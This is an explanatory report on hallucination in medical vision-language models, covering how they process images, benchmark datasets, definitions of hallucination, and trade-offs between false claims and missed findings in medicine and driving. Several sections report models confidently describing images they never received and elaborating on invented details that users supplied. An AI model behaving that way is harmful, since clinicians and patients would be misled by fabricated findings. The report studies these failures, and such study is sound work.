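# Hallucination in medical vision-language models and what preference training can do about it

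## How vision-language models read a medical image

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. Given a chest X-ray and an instruction to report on it, for example, the model drafts the findings that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Research groups build medical versions by training general models further on medical images and their captions or reports. Both general and medical models sometimes state things that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. In medicine, a hallucination may be a fracture that is not there or a tumour placed in the wrong lung. One proposed remedy is preference training, which adjusts a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better answer in each pair. To judge whether this training makes a model interpret images more accurately or only make fewer claims, one has to know how the model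 produces text from an image.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives a model a chest X-ray with no earlier images or notes. The X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion, a collection of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The model drafts, "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged since the prior study." The sentence reads like one from a competent report, and there is an effusion, but it is on the left, and the model was never given a prior study.

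### From pixels to words

Most current models have an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which describes a recent medical model, lists these three parts.

The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes for each a list of numbers that summarises its visual pattern. The model in *OpenMedQ* (2026) first shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which the encoder divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A hospital chest X-ray often has more than 2,000 pixels a side, so shrinking it removes much of the fine detail. Each patch covers about 3 cm a side on a full-size chest film, and a small effusion may show only as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Other models keep more detail. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google Research and Google DeepMind, takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, although its developers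 found that many medical tasks worked reasonably well at 448 by 448, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). A CT scan records a wider range of densities than one grey-scale picture can show, so the MedGemma team renders each slice at three contrast settings (bone and lung, soft tissue, brain) and feeds these in as the red, green and blue channels of a colour image.

The connector converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for text, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is a list of numbers. The connector can be very simple. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-used medical model, uses a single linear projection, which multiplies the numbers for every patch by the same matrix. The patches then take up places in the input just as words do.

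The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. Write m for the image, q for the question or instruction, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer y. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

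p(y | m, q) = p(y₁ | m, q) × p(y₂ | m, q, y₁) × p(y₃ | m, q, y₁, y₂) × …

The image m appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't fix how much it affects each token's probability. After "Small right pleural", the token "effusion" is almost certain whatever the X-ray looks like. "Unchanged since the prior study" is a stock phrase that could end thousands of reports. In the invented draft, the image could matter most when the model chose between "left" and "right". To use the image correctly there, the model must also have learned that a frontal chest X-ray shows the patient's left side on the viewer's right. Once the model writes "right", every later token depends on that word, and plain token-by-token generation can't change it.

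In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to questions about images when given only the text. They removed the images from questions covering 20 image categories and gave the questions to frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images. The group also trained a small language model, which had no image encoder, on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat both the frontier models and the radiologists on held-out questions.

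These results show that specific, fluent and often correct text about an X-ray is poor evidence that the model used the X-ray. They do not prove that a model ignores an image when it has one. The small text-only model was also trained on questions from the same benchmark, so it could learn their patterns, and newer frontier models may be better at detecting that an image is missing.

### Three tasks and five data sets

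Research on medical vision-language models mostly concerns three tasks, and *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests its models on all three.

In visual question answering, the model receives an image and a question. A closed question offers a fixed choice of answers ("Is there a pleural effusion?"), while an open one lets the model answer in its own words ("Where is the effusion?"). The usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers.

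In image captioning, the model describes the main findings of a single image, which can come from any branch of medicine. Kim and colleagues used 164 images from a medical exam question bank, including skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and scans.

In radiology report generation, a model has to produce the text that a radiologist would write about an examination. It isn't given a question about a particular finding, so it must also select what to mention. It can therefore err by omitting a visible finding as well as by adding something false.

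A handful of public data sets supply much of the material for training and testing:

- VQA-RAD: Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, had 15 clinical trainees write 3,515 questions about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen.
- SLAKE: Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *SLAKE*, paired 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images with 14,028 questions and answers in English and Chinese.
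- PathVQA: He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, used software to turn the captions of 4,998 pathology images into 32,799 questions, which they then proofread.
- MIMIC-CXR: Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, released 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations at one Boston hospital, with the radiologists' reports.
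- IU-Xray: Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, collected 3,996 reports and 8,121 images in Indiana, of which 3,955 reports and 7,470 images remain in the final set by the count in *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*.

The sets differ in how closely the text follows the picture. Lau and colleagues told their trainees that each question had to be answerable from the image alone. PathVQA's questions come from captions instead. One sample sentence, about scars that disappear after a year of abstinence, becomes the question "When are most scars gone?", which no image can answer. The MedGemma team removed PathVQA from its training data because of possible quality problems. SLAKE deliberately mixes questions about what is visible with questions that call for outside knowledge, such as the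 function of an organ, but labels which are which.

MIMIC-CXR has a subtler gap between image and text that is directly relevant to the invented draft. The radiologists who wrote the reports during ordinary clinical care could read a short summary of the patient's condition and compare the new image with earlier ones, so they could describe something as "unchanged" based on a real comparison. A model trained on single images with these reports gets the remark without the earlier image. It can then learn to include such phrases in a report, but it has no way to learn when they are true.

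### Training in stages

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the encoder commonly learns to match images with their captions. Supervised fine-tuning further trains the model to reproduce reference answers, such as a radiologist's report. Preference training is further training on comparisons. Each example contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same image and question or, in some versions, one answer with a preferred and a rejected image. The model learns to favor the preferred option over the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on these pairs directly, without a separate model to score the answers.

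The effect of a training stage depends on which of the three parts it changes. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med in two steps. First they adjusted only the connector, using 600,000 biomedical images and captions. Then they fine-tuned the connector and the language model together on conversations about 60,000 images. The encoder stayed frozen in both steps, so LLaVA-Med learned medical vocabulary and a medical style of answering, but its encoder still produced the same numbers for a given X-ray as it had before training.

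GPT-4 wrote the conversations from text alone. Li and colleagues gave it each image's caption, in some versions with sentences from the surrounding article, and asked it to write questions and answers as if it could see the image. In their printed example, the answer about a lesion's location in the lung comes from a sentence in the article. This was a cheap way to get a large training set, and it raised the model's conversation scores considerably, but the reference answers can therefore contain details that the image does not show.

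The MedGemma team retrained the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs so it would detect subtle differences between medical images. Nearly all of those pairs (32.6 million) used small patches of microscope slides, and only about 635,000 covered other kinds of medical image. For the last stage of training on images, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. They chose it because it generalised better than supervised fine-tuning in their tests.

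*Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) argues for such work on the encoder because later training is limited by the features the encoder supplies. If those features are the same for the lower left corner of the lung with and without a small effusion, training on the language side cannot recover the difference. That seems right, but in other cases the encoder may register the effusion and the language model may make too little use of it. A change to the language model or the connector could then help.

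### Seeing better and claiming less

Suppose a model gives every X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image suggests an effusion. An answer threshold turns this score into a statement by setting how much evidence is required before the model claims a finding. The table lists ten invented X-rays, five of which really show an effusion.

| X-ray | Effusion present? | Score | Claim at threshold 0.80? | Claim at threshold 0.40? |
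|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| C | yes | 0.70 | no | yes |
| D | no | 0.65 | no | yes |
| E | yes | 0.55 | no | yes |
| F | no | 0.45 | no | yes |
| G | yes | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | no | 0.25 | no | no |
| I | no | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | no | 0.05 | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding on which the model claims it. The false-claim rate is the share of images without the finding on which the model claims it. At a threshold of 0.40, the model claims an effusion on four of the five X-rays that have one (A, B, C and E) and on two of the five that do not (D and F), so sensitivity is 80% and the false-claim rate is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 eliminates the false claims but lowers sensitivity to 40%. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed effusion and a false alarm would each do in a given use.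 The false-claim rate is different from the share of claims that are false, which is a third at 0.40 because two of the model's six claims are wrong.

The scores are the same at both settings, so the model's discrimination is too. Discrimination is how well the model separates images that show the finding from images that do not, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-claim rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with an effusion scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting half. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Three are in the wrong order (D scores above E and G, and F scores above G), so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect ordering is 1.

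Suppose that X-ray G shows a small effusion like the one in the invented case, and that better training raises its score from 0.30 to 0.50. AUROC rises to 23/25, or 0.92. With the threshold at 0.48, the model finds all five effusions and makes only one false claim (D). No threshold could have achieved this with the old scores, because detecting G required a threshold of 0.30 or lower, which would have produced false claims on both D and F.

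For a yes-or-no question, researchers can compute a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. A written report doesn't provide such a score for each finding. The threshold for reporting an effusion, for example, is implicit in how readily the model writes "effusion", and training that makes the word less likely on every image will tend to remove true findings along with false ones.

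## What counts as a hallucination in an answer about a medical image

The invented draft, "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged since the prior study", contains two kinds of error. The X-ray contradicts "right". It neither confirms nor contradicts "unchanged", because a single image can't show change. Definitions of hallucination differ on whether they include both errors, and on whether they include a missed effusion or a wrong drug recommendation. This is part of why published hallucination rates differ.

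### A narrow and a broad definition

Under the narrow definition, a hallucination is a statement in the output that the image does not support. Applying this definition requires comparing only the text and the image. The statement's cause and potential harm don't matter, so a wrong remark about a patient's necklace counts as much as an invented fracture. Errors unrelated to the image don't count.

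*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition. Its first version, from March 2025, counts "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". The November 2025 revision counts output that is incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported and that could alter a clinical decision. Both versions include false statements about drugs, guidelines and published trials, with or without an image. In one example, a model recommends tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, although amoxicillin is the safe choice. Nobody could detect that error by checking an image. Under the revision's condition about clinical decisions, the necklace no longer counts, and somebody has to judge what a doctor would have done with each error. *Can We Trust AI Doctors?*, a survey of the field by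 Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, also treats text-only and image models under one heading.

The broad definition suits a hospital that wants to know how often a model could mislead its staff. The narrow one is better for testing whether training improves a model's interpretation of images, because it isolates the link between image and text. But it must also account for any notes or earlier scans the model receives, since a remark taken correctly from the notes is not a hallucination just because the image doesn't show it. In this report, a hallucination is therefore a statement in the output that neither the image nor the supplied record supports.

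### Errors close to hallucination

The table applies both definitions to invented outputs for an X-ray that shows a small left effusion and nothing else.

| Output | Kind of error | Unsupported by image or record? | Hallucination for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left effusion. Fractured rib." | invention | yes | yes |
| "The heart is of normal size." | omission of the effusion | no | unclear |
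| "Pneumonia at the base of the left lung." | misreading of the effusion | yes | yes |
| "Small left effusion. Effusions never need follow-up." | missing medical knowledge | no | yes |
| "It is small", in reply to "How large is the right effusion?" | agreement with a false premise | yes | yes |

An omission is a failure to mention something visible in the image. If the model writes "No pleural effusion" when the image shows one, it has made a false statement, and that is a hallucination even though the statement denies a finding. Raters do not always distinguish the two. When physicians checked model output for Kim and colleagues, one of them marked a GPT-4o summary as hallucinated because it left out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, which is a serious omission from the patient's history but not a hallucination. A rate that mixes omissions with false claims is of little use for telling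 whether a model has become better at interpreting images or only makes fewer claims.

A model misreads an image when it mistakes something visible for something else, such as the blunted corner of the lung for pneumonia. The resulting statement counts as a hallucination because the image doesn't support it. It's often impossible to tell from the text alone whether the model misread a shadow or invented the pneumonia from stock phrases. Better image features could correct a misreading but would do little about a stock phrase that the model writes whatever the image shows. In other cases, competent radiologists may disagree about whether a hazy patch is pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung. The image then supports "opacity" but neither diagnosis firmly, so any count of hallucinations depends on who reads the image.

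Missing knowledge causes errors in general claims about medicine, such as the sentence about follow-up in the table. More images would not help a model correct these errors. In practice, they can overlap with errors in reading the image, because a model also needs medical knowledge to name what an image shows.

An answer can hallucinate by accepting a false premise from the user. If the user asks about the size of a right effusion that isn't there, the reply "It is small" implies that it exists. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* tested this in text. It used 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or condition, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Across six language models and several settings, the rate ranged from 50% to 82%.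 A cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. The prompt cannot have taught the models any medicine, so a good part of the error must have come from their readiness to accept what they were told.

### Three hard cases

An answer that the image supports is not a hallucination on either definition, even if the model never used the image. For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Is there a pleural effusion?" because most such questions in its training data had that answer, and the X-ray might happen to show one. Gu (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 guessed the correct answer without the input image and justified it with faulty reasoning. Judging such a response statement by statement would catch any visual details invented to justify the answer, but scoring only the answer would miss them. A model can therefore have a low hallucination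 rate without using the images.

The reference to a prior study, by contrast, can be true and still be a hallucination. The hospital may well have an earlier X-ray on file, and the effusion may be unchanged. But the model received neither that X-ray nor a note about it, so nothing in its input supports the claim. A scorer who compares the draft with the radiologist's report would still mark "unchanged" as correct, because the radiologist had the earlier X-ray. The word matters clinically because a doctor may leave a stable effusion alone but investigate a new one.

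In the third case, the model writes "right" instead of "left". This is a hallucination because the draft reports fluid where the image shows none, and also an omission because the draft never mentions the left effusion. One could instead call it a misplaced finding and give partial credit, since the draft is correct that there is a small effusion. A score that checks only whether the word "effusion" appears in both texts would record no error, even though the side is the most important detail for a doctor about to drain the fluid with a needle.

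### What the broad definition measures in practice

Kim and colleagues combined a benchmark, an audit by physicians and a survey. For the benchmark, they compared 11 models on the seven tasks of Med-HALT, a set of tests for medical hallucination. Three tasks test reasoning by asking a model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, recognise that none of the options is correct, or identify a nonsense question. The other four test recall of the medical literature, for example by asking for an article's title given its PubMed number. A correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 0.25, so errors that come only from missing knowledge also lower the hallucination score.

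In the March 2025 version, general models such as Gemini 2.0 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview hallucinated least, while the medical models PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated on around 60% of the tests. Asking a model to think step by step helped fairly consistently, and internet search helped some models more than others. Kim and colleagues infer that broad reasoning ability matters more than medical training. The comparison can't quite establish that, because the medical models were adapted from early open models, one with only 13 billion parameters, so they also differed from the general ones in age and probably size. Isolating the effect of medical training would require comparing the same model before and after it.

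For the audit, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked the output of five models on 20 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. GPT-4o had hallucination rates of 24.6%, 18.7% and 22.0% on these tasks, respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had rates of 0.5% or less on all three tasks and no hallucinations in diagnosis. The paper concludes that every model hallucinated least in diagnosis, but GPT-4o hallucinated least when interpreting laboratory results. The paper also gives two different diagnosis rates for one of the Gemini models.

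The annotators also agreed fairly little with each other. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two annotators shared by the number of labels either of them used, so 1 means full agreement. The score was 0.27 for the type of hallucination and 0.35 for the level of risk. They call this moderate. It seems low for a hallucination rate that is supposed to rank models, although a gap as wide as that between GPT-4o and o1 would probably remain despite the disagreement. The low agreement also suggests that the broad definition is hard to apply consistently, even for doctors with written criteria and examples.

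The survey ran from September to December 2024, and 70 of its 75 participants completed it. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians, although it is often described as a survey of clinicians. Another 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. In the first version, 37 respondents reported encountering hallucinations, most often in literature reviews (38 mentions) and data analysis (25). Patient diagnosis had 15 mentions and treatment recommendations had 13. To deal with hallucinations, 51 respondents checked other sources and 12 asked a colleague or expert. Twenty-two respondents rated the effect of hallucinations on their work as "low", 21 rated it as "moderate", and only seven chose one of the two highest levels.

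The figures in the revised abstract are higher, with 91.8% of respondents having encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% believing they could harm patients. Neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70, so each was probably calculated from fewer responses. The questionnaire asked about encounters on a scale from "never" to "frequently", so the increase from 37 people may only reflect which answers the researchers counted as an encounter. The survey shows that users of these tools encounter hallucinations, but its sample is too small and self-selected to show how common they are.

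Almost all of this concerns text. Med-HALT consists of written questions and bibliographic records, the case records are mainly prose and laboratory values, and the survey respondents did not name reading images as a task. Images appear in a few illustrations, such as one where a model calls the heart the biggest organ in a picture that shows a bigger lung, and in the audit's diagnosis prompt, which refers to the case's images, though the audit does not score them separately. The study is good evidence that language models make consequential medical errors, but it offers very little on how often a model reports a finding that an X-ray does not show.

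### Descriptions of images that did not exist

A March 2026 preprint by Asadi and colleagues at Stanford distinguishes hallucinations from "mirages". It had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. The group uses "hallucination" only for details that a model invents within a valid task, such as an extra finding on a real X-ray. A "mirage" is a confident description of an input that the model never received. Under the definition used here, the descriptions in a mirage are also hallucinations, because nothing the model was given supports them. The separate term is still useful because an answer based on a mirage may be correct.

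The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", all asked without an image. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other response counted as a mirage. The average mirage rates of more than 60% came from this plain version of the test. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates reached 90–100%. Responses from consumer chat interfaces mentioned the missing image more often than those from programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when a line was added saying there was one attachment.

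The scoring is somewhat crude, because a response that neither hedges nor describes anything would also count as a mirage. Still, the printed examples leave little doubt that mirages occur. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that was not provided, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with the appropriate textbook details. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) study the same behaviour and also argue that it inflates benchmark scores.

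There is less evidence for a bias towards serious diagnoses. It comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which the group asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five non-existent images: a chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology image and photograph of a mole. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent single results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. The prompt stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which somewhat encourages the model to name a disease. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-5 described a missing chest X-ray as normal. So the bias is real for one model under a leading prompt, but it is unclear how far it extends to other models. Even so, if an upload fails unnoticed, a patient could get a melanoma warning when the model has received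 no photograph.

The text-only model that came first on ReXVQA had only 3 billion parameters. After training on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have memorised the answers in pretraining, because its base version came out about nine months before the benchmark. The radiologists presumably hadn't practised on the benchmark's questions, so we can learn a great deal about ReXVQA from this result, but not whether a text model could replace a radiologist.

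The finding that frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images needs a similar caution, because part of the accuracy they kept is due to chance. The VQA-RAD test in this study has 430 yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. That is two-thirds of the accuracy of a model that scores 75% with images. Chance explains less on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam benchmark with five options per question. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions (44%) correctly without images, while guessing would score 20%.

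Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance for five options. Some of that drop comes from the selection itself, which discards questions the models guessed correctly by luck and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The group therefore uses the cleaned scores to compare those three models, not as absolute measures of visual ability.

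### Causes, shown and conjectured

The best-established cause is the text that comes with the image. A question can give away its answer through its wording, its options or the habits of whoever wrote it, as the text-only success on ReXVQA shows. A question can also presuppose a finding, as "What type of fracture is visible?" does. In experiments, adding a sentence that implied an image raised the mirage rate, and models elaborated on the invented details in the 300 case descriptions. Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that the model works in two different modes, which is one interpretation of the change in accuracy, but they acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

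Why training should leave a model so dependent on text is a matter of hypothesis, though a plausible one. Standard training lowers a loss, which for one answer is

loss = −[ln p(y₁ | m, q) + ln p(y₂ | m, q, y₁) + …]

with image m, question q and answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, as before. Suppose a report has 100 tokens and a model that ignores the image has a total loss of 50. Suppose also that effusions in the training reports are equally often on the left and on the right. Without the image, the model can do no better than give each side a probability of 0.5, which costs ln 2, or about 0.69. Learning to read the side from the image would save at most that amount, about 1.4% of the total. An error that could send a needle into the wrong side of the chest barely registers in the quantity that training reduces.

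*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes the general argument that if images add very little to what the questions already reveal about the answers, a model that ignores images comes close to the lowest possible loss. More data of the same kind will not distinguish it from a model that uses them. This condition doesn't hold everywhere. Across the paper's ten domains, the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, and a model that ignored the image would do much worse in the domains at the upper end.

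The same paper suggests that mirages occur because training data never contain questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model gets no examples of the right response. It may then answer as if it had been given the kind of image that its training data make likely for such a question. Images tend to enter collections because something about them is noteworthy, which would explain a lean towards disease. This explanation fits the Gemini results, but nobody has tested it, for example by training otherwise identical models on collections with different shares of normal images.

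A likely source of invented references to earlier scans is training on data sets such as MIMIC-CXR, where single images are paired with reports that compare them with previous ones. It is less certain how much of the problem this mismatch explains. A clean test would be to train one model on the original reports and another on reports with the comparisons removed, then count the invented references in each model's output. Some researchers have used preference training to suppress such references.

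Weak perception of small lesions is the least certain of the proposed causes, although image resolution makes it plausible. When a chest film about 42 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels a side, each pixel covers roughly 1.9 mm, so a 6 mm nodule spans about three pixels. At 896 pixels a side, it spans about 13. A model that can't detect the nodule would presumably omit it, so poor perception produces a hallucination only when something else, such as a leading question or a stock phrase, supplies the missing content. If a model still reports a lesion after it has been erased from the image, the report doesn't depend on the lesion, but this test can't show whether the encoder or the language model is at fault.

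## What makes a use risk-sensitive: medicine, driving and help for blind people

If a model places a small effusion on the wrong side in a teaching exercise, the student finds the correct side in the answer key. If a doctor is about to drain the fluid, the same error could injure the patient. The hallucination is identical, so the difference in risk comes from the use. A use is risk-sensitive when a wrong statement can cause serious harm and is hard to catch or undo in time. Four conditions help to judge this:

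- Severity: how bad the harm is if someone acts on a wrong statement.
- Unequal costs: how much more harm a miss does than a false claim, or the reverse.
- Checking: how hard it is for the person who receives the output to discover the error.
- Time: how long that person has to correct it before the harm occurs.

A use is risk-sensitive only if errors can do serious harm. A wrong caption on a holiday photo does little damage even if nobody notices it. A serious error is more likely to lead to an injury when checking is difficult or time is short. If one kind of error does more harm than another, that doesn't in itself make a use more dangerous, but it determines which kind a developer should reduce first, and a developer can't decide that from a hallucination rate alone.

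### When fewer false claims do more harm

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), where air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. At 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-claim rate, the model finds 18 of the 20 but claims a collapse on 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 claims (about 27%) are right, because so few of the X-rays show the condition. Further training then halves the false-claim rate but lowers sensitivity to 70%.

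| Per 1,000 X-rays | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 18 | 14 | −4 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| False claims | 49 | 24.5 | −24.5 |
| Share of claims that are right | 27% | 36% | +9 points |

A developer who counted only false claims would call this a clear success. But the hospital has exchanged 24.5 false claims for 4 extra misses, so the change helps only if a miss costs less than 24.5 / 4, or about six, false claims. In general, let π be the share of images with the finding, ΔF the fall in the false-claim rate and ΔS the fall in sensitivity. The change helps if

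cost of a miss / cost of a false claim < (1 − π) × ΔF / (π × ΔS)

With the numbers above, the right side is 0.98 × 0.025 / (0.02 × 0.20), or 6.1. If 20% of the patients had a collapsed lung, as might happen in a group whose doctors already suspect one, the right side would be only 0.5. The same training would then help only if a miss were less than half as bad as a false claim, which is hard to believe for this condition.

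Doctors rarely state such ratios, but their decisions imply them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the same calculation in reverse, turning a harm ratio of 4 into a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. In the X-ray example, 4 of the 28.5 claims removed by training were true, or 14%. A doctor who would want to follow up a 14% chance of a collapsed lung should therefore prefer the model before training.

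Sensible ratios vary widely. For breast cell samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or for further tissue tests. At 5%, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times as much. A ratio of six is within that range, so reasonable people could disagree about a change like the one in the table.

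A test of commercial software produced figures much like the invented ones. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, ran the software on the X-rays of 499 consecutive patients, ten of whom had a collapsed lung. At the manufacturer's setting, it found seven of the ten and made 23 false claims. At the strictest setting, it found three, and the reported share of correct claims (30%) implies about seven false ones. The stricter setting avoids about 16 false claims but misses four more collapsed lungs, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about four times the harm of a false claim.

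The radiologists' routine reports also found seven of the ten, but with only about two false claims. The software did not come near that result at any threshold in the study, so it would have needed better discrimination. The comparison is a little unfair to the software because most patients also had a side view that it did not analyse. Ten cases are also too few for precise rates. A vision-language model that learns to write "pneumothorax" less often faces the same trade-off between false claims and missed cases, so fewer hallucinations do not automatically make it safer.

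### How false findings and false reassurance harm patients

*A Case of Pseudo-pneumothorax with Complications* (Niazi, Minko and colleagues, 2018) describes how a false finding harmed a patient. A 75-year-old man was under anaesthesia for an appendix operation when a radiologist called the operating room to report a collapsed right lung. His circulation was stable, but because he was on a ventilator, the team put a drain into his chest as a precaution. The supposed collapse was a skin fold, and the drain had entered the lung and caused bleeding. Half an hour after the team took out his breathing tube, he began coughing up blood, and then his heart stopped. Doctors restored his circulation after 15 minutes.

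A person made that error, and one case can't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows how a few wrong words can lead to an invasive procedure within minutes. AI systems make the same mistake. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists skin folds, rib edges and chest tubes among the common causes of their false positives.

Most false findings probably do less damage. According to *Navigating the Spectrum*, when software mistakes a shadow for a lung nodule, the patient usually has a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation, and spends some days worrying. In that study, the software alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who used it. A false nodule can also lead to a biopsy if the scan is inconclusive, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to treatment for a disease the patient doesn't have.

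A missed finding is harder to discover than a false one. A false finding often leads to another test, which may expose the error, but a mistaken report of "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) may end the search. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* points out that delayed treatment of a collapsed lung can lead to a tension pneumothorax, which is life-threatening.

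The cost calculation also ignores that some misses do more harm than others. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, an older X-ray classifier, on collapsed lungs with and without a chest tube. CheXNet did poorly on those without a tube and notably better as the share with tubes rose. A tube usually means a doctor has already found and treated the problem, so the misses were mainly in patients who still needed the diagnosis. An average sensitivity would not have shown this.

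Medicine has ways to check. Ultrasound detects a collapsed lung more often than an X-ray of a patient lying down, according to the reviews cited in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, although the accuracy of ultrasound depends on the operator. A CT scan can settle most remaining doubts, and a radiologist normally reviews a draft report before anyone acts on it. There are often hours to do this, but in the appendix case the team had only minutes and skipped the second test.

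### Driving

Driving leaves much less time to catch a mistake. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a false statement about the road can cause a crash before anyone has finished reading it. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than imagining one, because the pedestrian may die, while needless braking only sometimes leads to a rear-end collision. An attentive driver can check the model's claim by looking at the road, but a passenger who has stopped watching can't do so in time. Using a model to explain recorded drives to engineers is much safer, because nobody has to act on its answer at once.

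*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) put frontier models in control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked by cones in a parking lot. The car drove slowly, but it could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the halfway point in up to three attempts each. The test measures control and response speed as well as vision, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily involve a hallucination.

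Better evidence on hallucination comes from tests that degrade or remove the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built one called DriveBench, described in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, which has 20,498 questions. They tested 12 models on clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, darkness and a failed camera) and completely black images. On three-way questions about what other road users were doing, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones, while guessing would score about 33%. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which was often enough for a plausible guess.

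This was not true of every model. Without images, LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55.0% to 34.5%, and the largest Qwen2-VL model from 60.0% to 23.5%. GPT-4o's result may also be partly due to how the group chose its questions. They favoured ones that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which would include some it could guess from the text. It is harder to dismiss the comparison with people, who lost a good deal of accuracy on damaged images while most models barely changed. The models' stable scores suggest that many of their answers never depended much on the image, rather than that the models are robust.

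When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, most models became less accurate, partly because they more often replied that they could not tell. In a car, that reply would often be the better one. The models could recognise a poor image but seldom mentioned the problem unprompted.

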